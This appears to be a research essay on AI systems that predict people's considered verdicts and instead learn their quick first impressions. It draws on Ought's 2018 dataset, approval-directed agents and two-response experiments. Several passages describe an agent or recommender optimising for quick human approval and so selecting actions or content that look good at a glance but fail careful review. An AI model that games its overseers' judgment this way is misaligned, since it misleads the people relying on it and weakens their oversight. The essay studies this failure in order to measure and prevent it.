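# Predictors that learn the fast judgment instead of the deliberated verdict

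## How copying a first impression can pass for predicting a considered verdict

Developers can train an AI system to predict the conclusion a person would reach after careful thought, rather than the answer that person gives on the spot. These predictions are useful where thinking carefully about every case is impractical, as in fact-checking, medical advice or the review of scientific papers. They are also easy to overrate, because people usually keep their first answer after thinking a question over. A system that has learned only their first reactions will therefore still match most of their considered answers.

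While running for US president in 2012, Mitt Romney claimed that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but cut it. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation interested in machine learning and deliberation, opens with this claim because anyone can make a quick guess about it, while a confident answer probably takes some research. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides of a talk on the same project, Owain Evans imagines a judge called Alice assessing the claim. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine minutes, and 0% after long research, perhaps five days of it. She gives another claim, that Barack Obama would enforce Sharia law, 0% at the start and at every later point.

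A *fast judgment* is the answer a person gives within seconds or after a brief look. A *deliberated verdict* is the answer the same person gives to the same question after time, research or discussion. A *change case* is a case in which the verdict differs from the fast judgment, and the *change rate* is the share of all cases that are change cases. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a 2018 technical report by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, separates fast from slow by the time taken and the use of outside information, not by the kind of thinking, so quick arithmetic still counts as fast.

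When people answer in probabilities, researchers must decide how far an answer has to move before it counts as changed. Evans counts an answer as changed when it crosses 50%. By that rule, Alice never changes her mind about Romney, because she starts at exactly 50%, even though she ends up certain. Evans makes Alice's verdict the target, even if it is wrong, because the judgments he ultimately cares about depend on preferences. A *re-ask control*, in which a researcher asks the same question again without added deliberation, measures how many answers change by chance.

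### Why predict the verdict at all

This work has aims well beyond fact-checking. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an AI system that chooses its actions by predicted approval. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh never actually does the rating, the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that the real one has no time for, with assistants, computers and hindsight to help him. He can do this for every one of the billions of small decisions Arthur might make in a second. These advantages depend on Arthur predicting the rating Hugh would give after long consideration. If Arthur has instead learned to predict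 Hugh's immediate reaction, it will choose actions that look good to Hugh at first glance.

The predictor has to learn from deliberation that really took place, because nobody can run the hypothetical deliberation. Christiano accepts this limitation in *Abstract approval-direction*, a later Arbital essay. Supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) needs actual reflection to supply the answers, so the reflection is limited to something like week-long interactions between people and existing AI systems.

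The idea still has followers. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses MONA, a method that optimises actions according to a human's sense of whether they are good. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a forum post that rejects Christiano's training methods but keeps his picture of the agent, estimates that such a system would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations. That is far more than anyone could hire people to make, so a learned substitute for the human has to make them. The post takes up the researcher Abram Demski's worry about what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's. A predictor of fast judgments matches the person's considered verdict except where deliberation would change the first judgment.

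### Two ways to end up with a copy

Sometimes the developer supplies the fast judgment as an input. Evans's version of the task gives the predictor both the statement and the guess Alice makes after 20 seconds, because the guess is quick to collect and provides some information about the verdict. The predictor may then fail to improve on the guess and simply return it.

Researchers have clearly seen this failure in simulated driving and robotics. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to drive from recordings of an expert. The expert brakes at a red light, keeps braking, and presses the throttle when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right at every instant but one, so its error is low on both the training recordings and held-out recordings. If it controlled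 a car, however, it would keep braking and never set off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. The parallel with verdicts is limited because a driving policy has only its own last action to repeat, so one missed change can leave it repeating the wrong action indefinitely. A predictor of verdicts gets a new fast judgment with every case and stays right most of the time, so its failure does less damage and is harder to notice.

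A predictor that sees only the case, and never the person's first answer, can also end up copying first answers by learning the surface features that produce them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first but turns out to be full of inaccuracies once somebody tracks down the sources. A predictor that learns from students' considered ratings might rely on clear sound and a confident speaker, because lectures with those qualities usually earn good ratings. Such a feature is called a *shortcut* because it agrees with the right answer in most training cases but is not what makes the answer right. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) uses "copycat problem" in roughly this broad sense, for any model that appears to perform well while relying on unintended shortcuts.

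If the inputs include no fast judgment, a developer can detect the copying only by collecting fast judgments separately and comparing them with the predictions. Fast judgments are often unavailable. Evans and colleagues looked at existing datasets of film reviews, reviewers' scores for papers and legal verdicts, and found slow judgments without a fast one from the same person. Withholding the fast judgment from the predictor doesn't reliably prevent copying either. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that policies trained by imitation commonly learn to recover the previous action from past observations when it is not an explicit input. A predictor could presumably recover a first impression in the same way from a medical file that mentions the admitting doctor's hunch.

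### A thousand yes-or-no cases

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a fast judgment and a deliberated verdict from the same person, and the two differ on 100 of them. That 10% is plausible, since 5 to 13% of answers in Evans's pilot crossed the 50% line from one time limit to the next. A predictor that always repeats the fast judgment matches the verdict 900 times. Its score, here 90% accuracy, is the *copy baseline*.

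Now suppose a predictor has learned something about deliberation. It correctly predicts 50 of the 100 changes but wrongly predicts changes to 45 of the 900 answers the person kept.

| | Person changed the answer | Person kept the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor departs from the fast judgment | 50 (H) | 45 (F) | 95 |
| Predictor repeats the fast judgment | 50 (M) | 855 (K) | 905 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

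It is right in 50 + 855 = 905 cases, so its accuracy differs from the copier's by half a percentage point. The two differ much more on the other measures. *Change recall* is the share of change cases in which the predictor gives the deliberated verdict. *Change precision* is the share of the predictor's departures from the fast judgment that match the deliberated verdict. *Skill over copying* is one minus the ratio of the predictor's error to the copy baseline's error, so zero means the predictor does no better than copying.

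| Measure | Formula | Copier | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (H + K) / (H + F + M + K) | 90% | 90.5% |
| Change recall | H / (H + M) | 0% | 50% |
| Change precision | H / (H + F) | undefined | 53% |
| Skill over copying | 1 − (M + F) / (H + M) | 0% | 5% |

Weather forecasters have long used measures like these. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by an international working group of meteorologists, gives the formulas under the names hit rate, success ratio and skill score, and lists persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, as a usual reference for skill. It also warns that accuracy is dominated by the most common outcome, which for rare weather is usually "no event". In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States were correct. Correct forecasts of no tornado made up most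 of that total, and critics soon showed that the measure was deficient. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats the episode as a turning point for the field. A rescoring in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives a 36% improvement over random chance, which is respectable but far below the 95% accuracy figure.

For yes-or-no questions, the skill formula simplifies to (H − F) / (H + M), the changes caught minus the false reversals, as a share of all changes. Skill is therefore positive only when change precision is above one half. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change. A predictor that catches 90 of those changes but wrongly reverses 90 kept answers has 90% accuracy and zero skill, the same as a copier that catches no changes.

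The 5% can also understate what the predictor has learned. Reversing 95 cases at random would catch nine or ten changes, so a predictor that catches 50 has learned a good deal about where changes happen. Skill over copying measures how much better the final answers are, which is a harder test than telling shaky answers from firm ones. The 5% is also weak evidence that the answers improved at all. The predictor and the copier disagree on 95 cases, of which the predictor gets 50 right and the copier 45. If a fair coin decided each of those cases, the predictor would do at least this well about one time in three. JWGFVR advises error bounds on all such scores, especially for rare events. An *enriched test set*, which contains more change cases than occur naturally, gives an evaluator more changes to count, but its change rate is higher than the predictor will meet in use.

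### When copying is the right answer to the wrong question

A predictor that copies the fast judgment may have failed to learn, or it may have perfect information and a badly chosen task. Let q be the probability, given all the predictor's information, that the person's verdict will differ from the fast judgment. Copying the fast judgment is right with probability 1 − q and reversing it is right with probability q, so the predictor maximizes accuracy by reversing when q is above one half and copying otherwise.

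Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 200 shaky ones, where q is 40%, and 800 firm ones, where q is 2.5%. On average, 80 of the shaky cases and 20 of the firm ones change, which again makes 100. A predictor that gets every q exactly right still finds no case where a change is more likely than not, so it is most accurate when it copies the first impression every time. It then scores 90% accuracy, zero change recall and zero skill. A predictor that has learned nothing about deliberation gets identical scores by always copying, because yes-or-no predictions discard the difference between a 40% and a 2.5% chance of change.

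Asking for the probability itself avoids the loss. Let x be the probability of a change that the predictor states, and let y be 1 if the person changed the answer and 0 if not. The squared error for the case is (x − y)², and forecasters call its average over all cases the Brier score. In a case whose true change probability is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)².

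The forecast x does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (x − q)² is zero only when x equals q, so 40% is the best forecast for a 40% chance, and rounding it down to zero adds 0.16 to the expected error. The averages over the 1,000 cases are as follows.

| Forecast of a change | Expected mean squared error | Skill over copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% in every case (copying) | 0.100 | 0% |
| 10% in every case | 0.090 | 10% |
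| 40% in shaky cases, 2.5% in firm ones | 0.0675 | 32.5% |

The flat forecast of 10% treats every case alike, but it beats copying just because it allows for changes. A fair evaluation under squared error should therefore also compare a predictor with the flat forecast. The exact forecast has a skill of 25% on that comparison. Evans and colleagues also score predictions by squared error. Their participants stated probabilities, so the target is each person's final probability, and the matching copy baseline would be their first one.

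All-or-nothing scoring ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others, as an example in Christiano's essay shows. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for sure whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because that is very probably the best action. Christiano suggests that Hugh reward a crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or punish a wrong crossing severely and excess caution only slightly. He says Hugh should probably do both.

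Unequal losses move the threshold for verdicts in the same way. If an overlooked change causes a loss of a and a false alarm causes a loss of b, it is worth treating the answer as doubtful when qa is greater than (1 − q)b, or equivalently when q is above b / (a + b). With equal losses, the threshold is one half. If overlooking a change is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10% and all 200 shaky cases exceed it. Deliberating on those 200 would recover about 80 of the 100 changes with a fifth of the work of researching every case. JWGFVR makes a similar allowance for fog at airports, where deliberate over-forecasting may be justified because a miss is so expensive. A predictor that gives calibrated probabilities doesn't need to over-forecast, because the user can set the threshold.

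### Is a copier good enough?

There is a decent case for accepting a predictor that copies fast judgments. Evans and colleagues put a single slow judgment at hours of human work, while fast judgments are orders of magnitude cheaper to collect and often free, because websites already record what people click on and like. They compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer and improves the answer if it runs longer. On very easy or hopelessly hard questions, the extra time changes little. Where mistakes do little harm, 90% accuracy at almost no cost may be the better choice. Christiano even counts a superficial overseer among the tolerable failures. He argues that if Hugh, the overseer, gave each action only a passing look, Arthur, the AI agent, would behave lackadaisically without turning against him, and people would quickly notice.

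A quick check of the answers gives little reassurance here. The mistakes of a predictor that copies first impressions are the answers that looked right at first, so another quick look will not expose them. Somebody has to do the research that the predictor was meant to make unnecessary.

The 100 changes matter more than a typical tenth of the cases because they include the errors that careful checking is meant to catch. People can tell that a lecture is inaudible without tracing its sources, but they need to check carefully to catch one that sounds fine and is wrong. In the 900 cases where the person kept the first answer, deliberation may have added only confidence. The copier gets all 100 cases where deliberation changed the answer wrong.

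The problem gets worse once a system acts on its predictions. Evans expects that optimising for easily obtained signals, such as quick human judgments or advertising revenue, may at first do well by the standard of slow judgment but will ultimately diverge from it. One plausible reason is that an agent searching thousands of possible actions for the highest predicted rating will tend to find ones that impress at a glance, including some that people would condemn after a longer look. The rate at which deliberation changes judgments in ordinary cases, say 10%, is then little guide to the rate among the actions the agent picks.

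## The 2018 Oxford and Ought dataset of fast and slow judgments

Evans and colleagues at Ought and Oxford University collected their own dataset because no existing one paired fast and slow judgments from the same person. They eventually called it an unlikely testing ground for the problem. Their explanation is more useful than most successful results would have been, and their published figures support a few further inferences.

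### Two tasks against the clock

In the Fermi task, participants judged which of two quantities was larger, using rough estimation and no outside help. One simple question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. A harder one was whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45 is less than 15 million. In the Politifact task, participants judged statements by US politicians and journalists, such as Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. They could use a search engine for this task, and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers were treated as the truth.

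Participants gave the probability that each statement was true. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, then another 60 seconds in which they could revise it, then another 180. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The answer at the end of the last period counted as the slow judgment, so deliberation lasted at most about four minutes for Fermi and eight for Politifact. Participants could stop early, and on very easy or very hard questions the slow judgment might take 30 seconds or less.

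An earlier pilot with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had already shown signs of problems. In the pilot results Evans presented, the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 79% on Fermi between the quickest and slowest judgments, but only from 56% to 65% on Politifact. Participants also became much more confident with time, and on Politifact their squared error tended to rise, because that measure penalizes unjustified confidence heavily. The researchers couldn't find a payment scheme that encouraged honest effort without tempting people to enter 50% every time or look up the Fermi answers.

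For the main experiment, they recruited volunteers through social media instead. Ought's web app, ThinkAgain, gave them feedback on their accuracy and calibration (whether the things they called 90% likely turned out true about 90% of the time). The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contain 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. This coverage is thin, with only four or five judgments per Politifact statement. A single participant supplied three at a time, so a model often had answers from only one or two people.

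### What the models had to predict

Evans and colleagues scored each model by its mean squared error in predicting all the slow judgments in a randomly chosen test set. The training data contained fast, medium and slow judgments.

In practice, a developer would collect many fast judgments and few slow ones. The researchers had both for every participant-question pair, so they simulated the shortage by hiding slow judgments from the training data, which they call masking. In the "light" condition, they removed the medium and slow judgments for 60% of pairs and only the slow judgment for another 30%, which left slow judgments for 10%. In the "heavy" condition, the figures were 90% and 7%, which left 3%. The "unmasked" condition kept all the slow judgments.

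Most of the models used collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's answer from the answers of similar people. One version (KNN) used the people whose answers matched most closely, another (SVD) described people and questions with a few hidden factors, and two neural versions learned such descriptions and used them to predict a sequence of judgments over time. A simpler model, a hierarchical Bayesian regression, pooled everybody's judgments on a question and fitted a linear trend, without using the question's wording or the person's identity.

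Two other predictors had access to the true answers. "Clairvoyant" predicted that everyone would give the true answer with full confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" predicted the average probability that people give to true statements if the statement was true, and the average they give to false statements if it was false.

| Mean squared error | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy |
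|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| KNN | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Neural | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Linear neural | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
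| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With no masking, the regression had the lowest error of any model without access to the truth. Its error was 29% lower than that of always guessing 50% on Fermi, and 10% lower on Politifact. The neural models barely beat that guess on Fermi. The regression didn't use the answerer's identity or the question's text, so its lower error suggests that the other models gained little from either.

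### Why the truth was a bad prediction

A predictor with perfect knowledge of the truth did far worse at predicting participants' judgments than one that always guessed 50%, because participants were often unsure or wrong and squared error penalizes confident predictions of unsure judgments.

Let p be the probability that a participant places on the correct answer. Clairvoyant's squared error is (1 − p)², and the error from guessing 50% is (p − 0.5)². Subtracting gives

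(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p.

Clairvoyant, which predicts the truth, has a smaller error than a guess of 50% only for participants who put more than 75% on the right answer. If a participant gives the right answer 60%, Clairvoyant's squared error is 0.16 and the guess's is 0.01. If a participant is confidently wrong and gives it 10%, the errors are 0.81 and 0.16.

The same formula gives the average probability that participants put on the correct answer after deliberating, which Evans and colleagues don't list. Clairvoyant's error on Fermi is 0.078 higher than that of the guess, so the average there must have been about 67%. On Politifact it was about 64.5%.

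Clairvoyant's errors of 0.216 and 0.242 also measure the participants' own accuracy, because the squared distance between the truth and a person's answer is the same in both directions. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, then, the Politifact volunteers as a group scored only slightly better against the fact-checkers' verdicts than if they had answered 50% every time. Anything a model could learn about how careful research changes a judgment had to come from that small improvement, or from changes that made the answers no more accurate.

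### The comparison with copying is missing

None of these scores measures how much a model improves on repeating the fast judgment. Evans and colleagues report neither a baseline that copies the fast judgment nor a separate score for cases where the judgment changed. Always guessing 50% is a weaker baseline than copying, as an invented example from Evans's talk illustrates. Alice first assigns probabilities of 50%, 50%, 50% and 0% to four political claims, and her final answers are 0%, 100%, 20% and 0%. Always guessing 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Copying her first answers gives about 0.15, because the errors are the same on the first three claims and there is no error on the fourth.

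In the real data, too, confident fast judgments were less likely to change, so copying them would probably have beaten the 50% guess. How well the regression did depends on the size of that margin. If copying scored 0.12 on Fermi, the regression's 0.098 would be a skill of 18% over copying. If copying scored 0.08, the regression would have done worse than a predictor that had learned nothing.

Even with that number, the published scores would be a poor test of copying, because the models mostly had no fast judgment from the same person to copy. To keep the test set separate, the researchers removed the matching medium judgment from the training data for every test case, and the matching fast judgment with 80% probability. They describe doing this before the light and heavy masking, which implies that it applied to all three conditions. A model therefore had the person's own fast judgment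 for only about one test case in five. Even in those cases, the regression could not give that judgment special weight, because it pooled the answers regardless of who gave them.

The models had a different task from a predictor that copies the fast judgment, since they mainly predicted what a person would conclude from other people's judgments and perhaps that person's answers to other questions. A fair comparison would give the fast judgment to both. The data would allow this comparison, because every slow judgment is paired with a fast one and Ought has put the human responses and the models in a public code repository. Later studies that reuse the data are hard to find.

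### Making up one's mind or changing it

Anyone running that contest would have to decide which answers had changed. Evans and colleagues found that fast judgments were often exactly 50% and then became more confident in one direction or the other. A person who goes from 50% to 80% has learned something but arguably hasn't changed their mind, since they had no earlier opinion to abandon. The pilot's 50% rule excludes such cases, while squared error includes them and gives them the same weight as some real reversals.

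| Fast judgment | Slow judgment | Crosses 50%? | Squared error of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | No | 0.09 |
| 65% | 95% | No | 0.09 |
| 35% | 65% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 45% | 55% | Yes | 0.01 |

If we counted any move of, say, 30 points as a change, the first three rows would fall in the same group, although only one of them is a reversal.

The difference matters for scoring because a model can beat the copier just by learning that people grow more confident. Suppose ten people give a fast judgment of 60%, and after thinking, nine end at 90% and one at 10%. Copying has a mean squared error of 0.106. A model that predicts 82% for all ten has an error of 0.058, a skill over copying of about 46%. But it hasn't identified the person who changed sides, and on that person its error is 0.52 against the copier's 0.25. A model of probability judgments can therefore have good skill over copying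 and zero change recall. An evaluator would need to score the reversals separately and add a baseline that pushes every fast judgment away from 50%.

### What went wrong, and the proposed repairs

The first problem Evans and colleagues identify is that the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow judgments were significantly more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommend tasks that need more thinking and research, in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly, since people avoid extra work that seems unlikely to help. But they also want fast judgments to help predict slow ones, and a task hard enough to separate the two could make the fast judgment useless for that purpose.

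The researchers also had trouble distinguishing participants by skill. When they ranked people on half of the Fermi data and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences between people, so this difficulty probably explains part of the neural models' poor performance. More answers per person, practice questions and less ambiguous wording would reduce the noise. Richer responses, such as written reviews, would carry more information than a probability but would be harder to model.

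They also suggested asking about preferences instead of facts. They had tried this in a third task, where they asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

The questions varied widely in difficulty, but with fewer than 2,500 per task, the models couldn't learn to tell from the text which ones were hard. The researchers proposed either a far larger dataset, made up mainly of fast judgments, or tasks better suited to pre-trained language models. Language models are much stronger now than in 2018, so this obstacle has presumably shrunk the most. But access to the truth removes only some of the error. Clairvoyant Mean, which was given the truth value of every Politifact statement, still scored 0.112, against 0.123 for the regression. Much of the remaining error came from differences in how people responded to equally true or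 equally false statements.

The project rested on the hope that a model could learn when a fast judgment is a good proxy for a slow one. A model that recognised the very easy and very hard questions could learn from fast labels on those, leaving the more expensive slow labels for the rest. The masking results look mildly encouraging. With slow judgments left for only 3% of training pairs, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over the 50% guess on Fermi and about 70% on Politifact. But the dataset's main flaw makes this result look better than it should, because replacing slow labels with fast ones makes little difference when the two are nearly the same. The model would also have to distinguish a 50% on a question nobody could work out from a 50% on a question that someone could work out in five minutes. The fast judgment is identical in both cases, so the model would have to use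 the question or other people's answers to tell them apart.

Two members of the team, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, tried predicting the slow judgments by hand from the training data. According to Ought's July *Progress update* (2018), they did about as well as the simple models and found the task very challenging. This is some evidence that the algorithms had not missed a pattern people could easily spot, though two people's attempts can't settle it. Ought counted that the project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time alone, and judged that it had produced "relatively little scientific gain". It still considered the problem important, but put further work on hold until it could use data from its factored cognition project, which breaks hard questions into small pieces for different people to answer. In its December *Progress update* (2018), Ought reported that it was not actively working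 on machine learning projects.

### Choosing by first impression

The experiment used fixed questions, and no model chose what people would see, so it can't test Evans's warning that a system optimised for fast judgments will eventually diverge from slow ones. He kept to classification to make the problem tractable. For systems that act on their predictions, his practical goal was that optimising for slow judgments should be competitive with optimising for easily collected signals, with a similar amount of training data and similar speed in use. Otherwise developers have an obvious reason to optimise for the easily collected signals.

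Recommendation systems are an everyday example. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes them as learning patterns of reactive rather than reflective behaviour, because their training signals mostly record fast reactions.

Evans and colleagues' example of video lectures can illustrate this with invented numbers. A site has 1,000 lectures that all seem useful at first, but only 900 are sound. The other 100 are deceptive, and a student who checked their sources would reverse the first judgment. The change rate is 10%, so a model that copies first impressions is correct on 90% of the lectures. The site recommends only lectures that make a top first impression, which 2% of the sound lectures and 20% of the deceptive ones do.

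| | Sound | Deceptive | Total | Reversed on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lectures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Recommended | 18 | 20 | 38 | 53% |

More than half of the lectures the model recommends would fail a careful check, even though the model is no worse at predicting than before. Selection multiplies the odds that a lecture is deceptive by the ratio of the two rates, 20% to 2%, or 10. The odds start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, so among the recommended lectures they are 10 to 9. If a stricter cut-off raised the ratio to 50, about 85% of the recommended lectures would be deceptive.

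The result depends on that ratio. If sound and unsound lectures made top first impressions equally often, selection would leave the share of unsound ones at 10%, and if sound lectures did so more often, that share would fall. Evans's warning therefore needs the extra premise that the features that produce the best first impressions are more common among things people would reject on reflection. This is plausible where someone gains by impressing viewers and saves effort by not checking facts, but much less plausible for a quality like audibility, where a bad first impression is usually right.

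A system that selects on first impressions also passes over good options that look bad. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an article based on an interview with Evans, Davey (2018) imagines an AI system proposing a change to a business plan that is brilliant but seems ridiculous to the owner. A system that relied on predicted fast judgments would rate the proposal low and never make it. Nobody would then deliberate about it, so the data would not show the error.

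The deceptive lectures are easier to find if somebody checks the recommended lectures rather than a random sample of the site. Evans and colleagues use five hours of fact-checking per lecture as an example. At that rate, checking all 1,000 lectures would take 5,000 hours, and checking the 38 recommended ones would take 190. Checking a random sample of 38 would also take 190 hours, but the sample would include, on average, fewer than one of the 20 deceptive lectures that students are being shown.

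*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on aligning recommender systems with human values, suggests an easier way to collect slow judgments. The site would show users a summary of their usage and the past month's recommendations, then ask them to reflect on it for some time and rate how happy they are with it. This should work fairly well for regret about wasted evenings, which people can recognise by thinking back. It would work less well for the lectures, because a student who never looked up the sources may still think highly of a deceptive lecture a month later.

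## How often people change their answer when given time to think

The score of a predictor that copies fast judgments depends on how often deliberation changes people's answers. In Evans's pilot, where people could adjust a probability as they went, 5 to 13% of answers changed from one time limit to the next. Psychologists who study reasoning measure the rate more directly by having people answer a problem within seconds, then showing them the same problem again with no time limit. On problems designed to mislead intuition, people change about one answer in nine. Researchers know much less about how many of those answers would have changed even without more time to think.

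### Answering the same problem twice

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four of these "two-response" experiments, run online with 419 people from the United States and Canada. Each person got eight probability problems and eight logic problems. In a typical probability problem, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers. Participants are told only that one randomly chosen member is strong, and are asked whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. "Strong" suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers 199 to 1, so the researchers count "engineer" as correct. A logic problem of the same kind asks whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water". The correct answer is no, even though roses are flowers.

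Half the problems, including these two, were conflict problems, in which the tempting answer was wrong. In the other half, the researchers removed the conflict, for instance by swapping the numbers of engineers and boxers, so that intuition and logic favoured the same answer.

The strictest of the four experiments went like this:

1. A pattern of four dots appears in a three-by-three grid for two seconds. The participant has to remember it, which keeps working memory busy.
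2. The problem appears a line at a time. Once the question is on the screen, the participant has three seconds to click on one of two answers.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
4. The same problem appears again with no time limit, and the participant gives a final answer and a second confidence rating.
5. The participant picks the dot pattern out of four candidates.

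The other three experiments restricted the first answer less. One only asked for a quick answer, one used only the deadline, and one used only the dots. The last tested people's memory of the dots before the second look, so that they could then think freely. The researchers set the deadline at three seconds because a separate group of 52 people needed almost that long just to read a problem and click. They discarded late first answers and any trial in which the participant misremembered the dots, about 17% of trials in the strictest experiment.

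### Corrections, spoiled answers and the large majority that stay put

Each pair of answers has one of four outcomes, since each answer can be right or wrong. The figures below pool the four experiments.

| First answer, then final answer | Probability, conflict | Logic, conflict | Probability, no conflict | Logic, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
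| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% | 90.1% | 73.0% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Changed in either direction | 13.3% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 9.1% |

A predictor that copied people's first answer would therefore match their final answer about 87% of the time on the conflict problems about probability and 90% of the time on those about logic. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would match their final answer only 40% and 48% of the time, respectively, because that is how often people's final answers were correct.

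When people's final answer to one of the conflict problems was correct, it had also been their first answer in 75% of cases for probability and 88% for logic. This surprised psychologists because, according to an influential theory, intuition produces the tempting answer and slow thinking has to correct it.

The table also does not show how little the changes improved accuracy. On the conflict problems about probability, people corrected 15% of their wrong first answers but abandoned 10% of their right ones. On those about logic, they corrected 11% and abandoned 8%. Overall, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for probability and 2.4 for logic. A model trained to predict these verdicts would have to learn when people abandon a right answer as well as when they correct a wrong one.

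### Does the pattern hold outside logic puzzles?

Bago and De Neys applied the same design to moral dilemmas in four studies, reported in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). The standard question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several others. There is no agreed right answer, so the four outcomes are the combinations of accepting or refusing the sacrifice in the first and final answers. The studies tested the theory that people first recoil from the harm and accept the sacrifice only after working through the consequences. In a review of this and later work, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys concludes that people who accept the sacrifice after deliberating have typically accepted it in their first answer too. He finds the same for choices between keeping money and sharing it, and says people rarely replace their first answer in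 any of the three fields. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the result to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

Other studies compare a hurried group with a separate, unhurried one. De Neys cites a meta-analysis by Rand in which limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by 3.1% on average, and a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which it lowered accuracy on reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. For moral dilemmas, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that about 540 people answering under time pressure chose the greater good in 48.6% of cases, against 45.3% for a similar number who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant.

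These comparisons can't show how often people change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the two-response data, 9.6% of the answers to the conflict problems about logic changed, but accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Similarly, a three-point difference between groups could mean that 3% of people changed their minds or that 20% did.

### Do the experiments undercount changes of mind?

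People may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. Bago and De Neys partly address this concern by noting that final accuracy in their experiments was in line with earlier studies that asked for only one answer. If giving a first answer had discouraged people from correcting themselves, accuracy should have been lower.

That reply works if people are reluctant only to make corrections, but less well if they are reluctant to change their answers at all. Suppose the pressure to be consistent had hidden half of all the changes on the conflict problems about logic. Without it, another 6% of answers would have changed from wrong to right and another 3.6% from right to wrong. The change rate would have doubled, but accuracy would have risen by only 2.4 points, too little to notice in a comparison with other researchers' studies. The volunteers in the Oxford and Ought dataset also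 revised answers they had already given, so the same pressure may have hidden changes there too.

The other common objection is that the first answers weren't purely intuitive, since a quick person can do some thinking in three seconds. De Neys replies that tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks typically don't change the results. In the 2017 experiments, correct first answers were no less common with the dot-memory task and deadline than when people were only asked to be quick. He concedes that nobody can rule this out, because there is no agreed number of seconds that separates intuition from deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* has the same difficulty and addresses it by repeating a two-response study with a deadline half a second shorter and a more complicated pattern to remember.

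Although this objection is important for theories of the mind, it matters very little for predicting verdicts, because a fast judgment can involve any kind of thinking.

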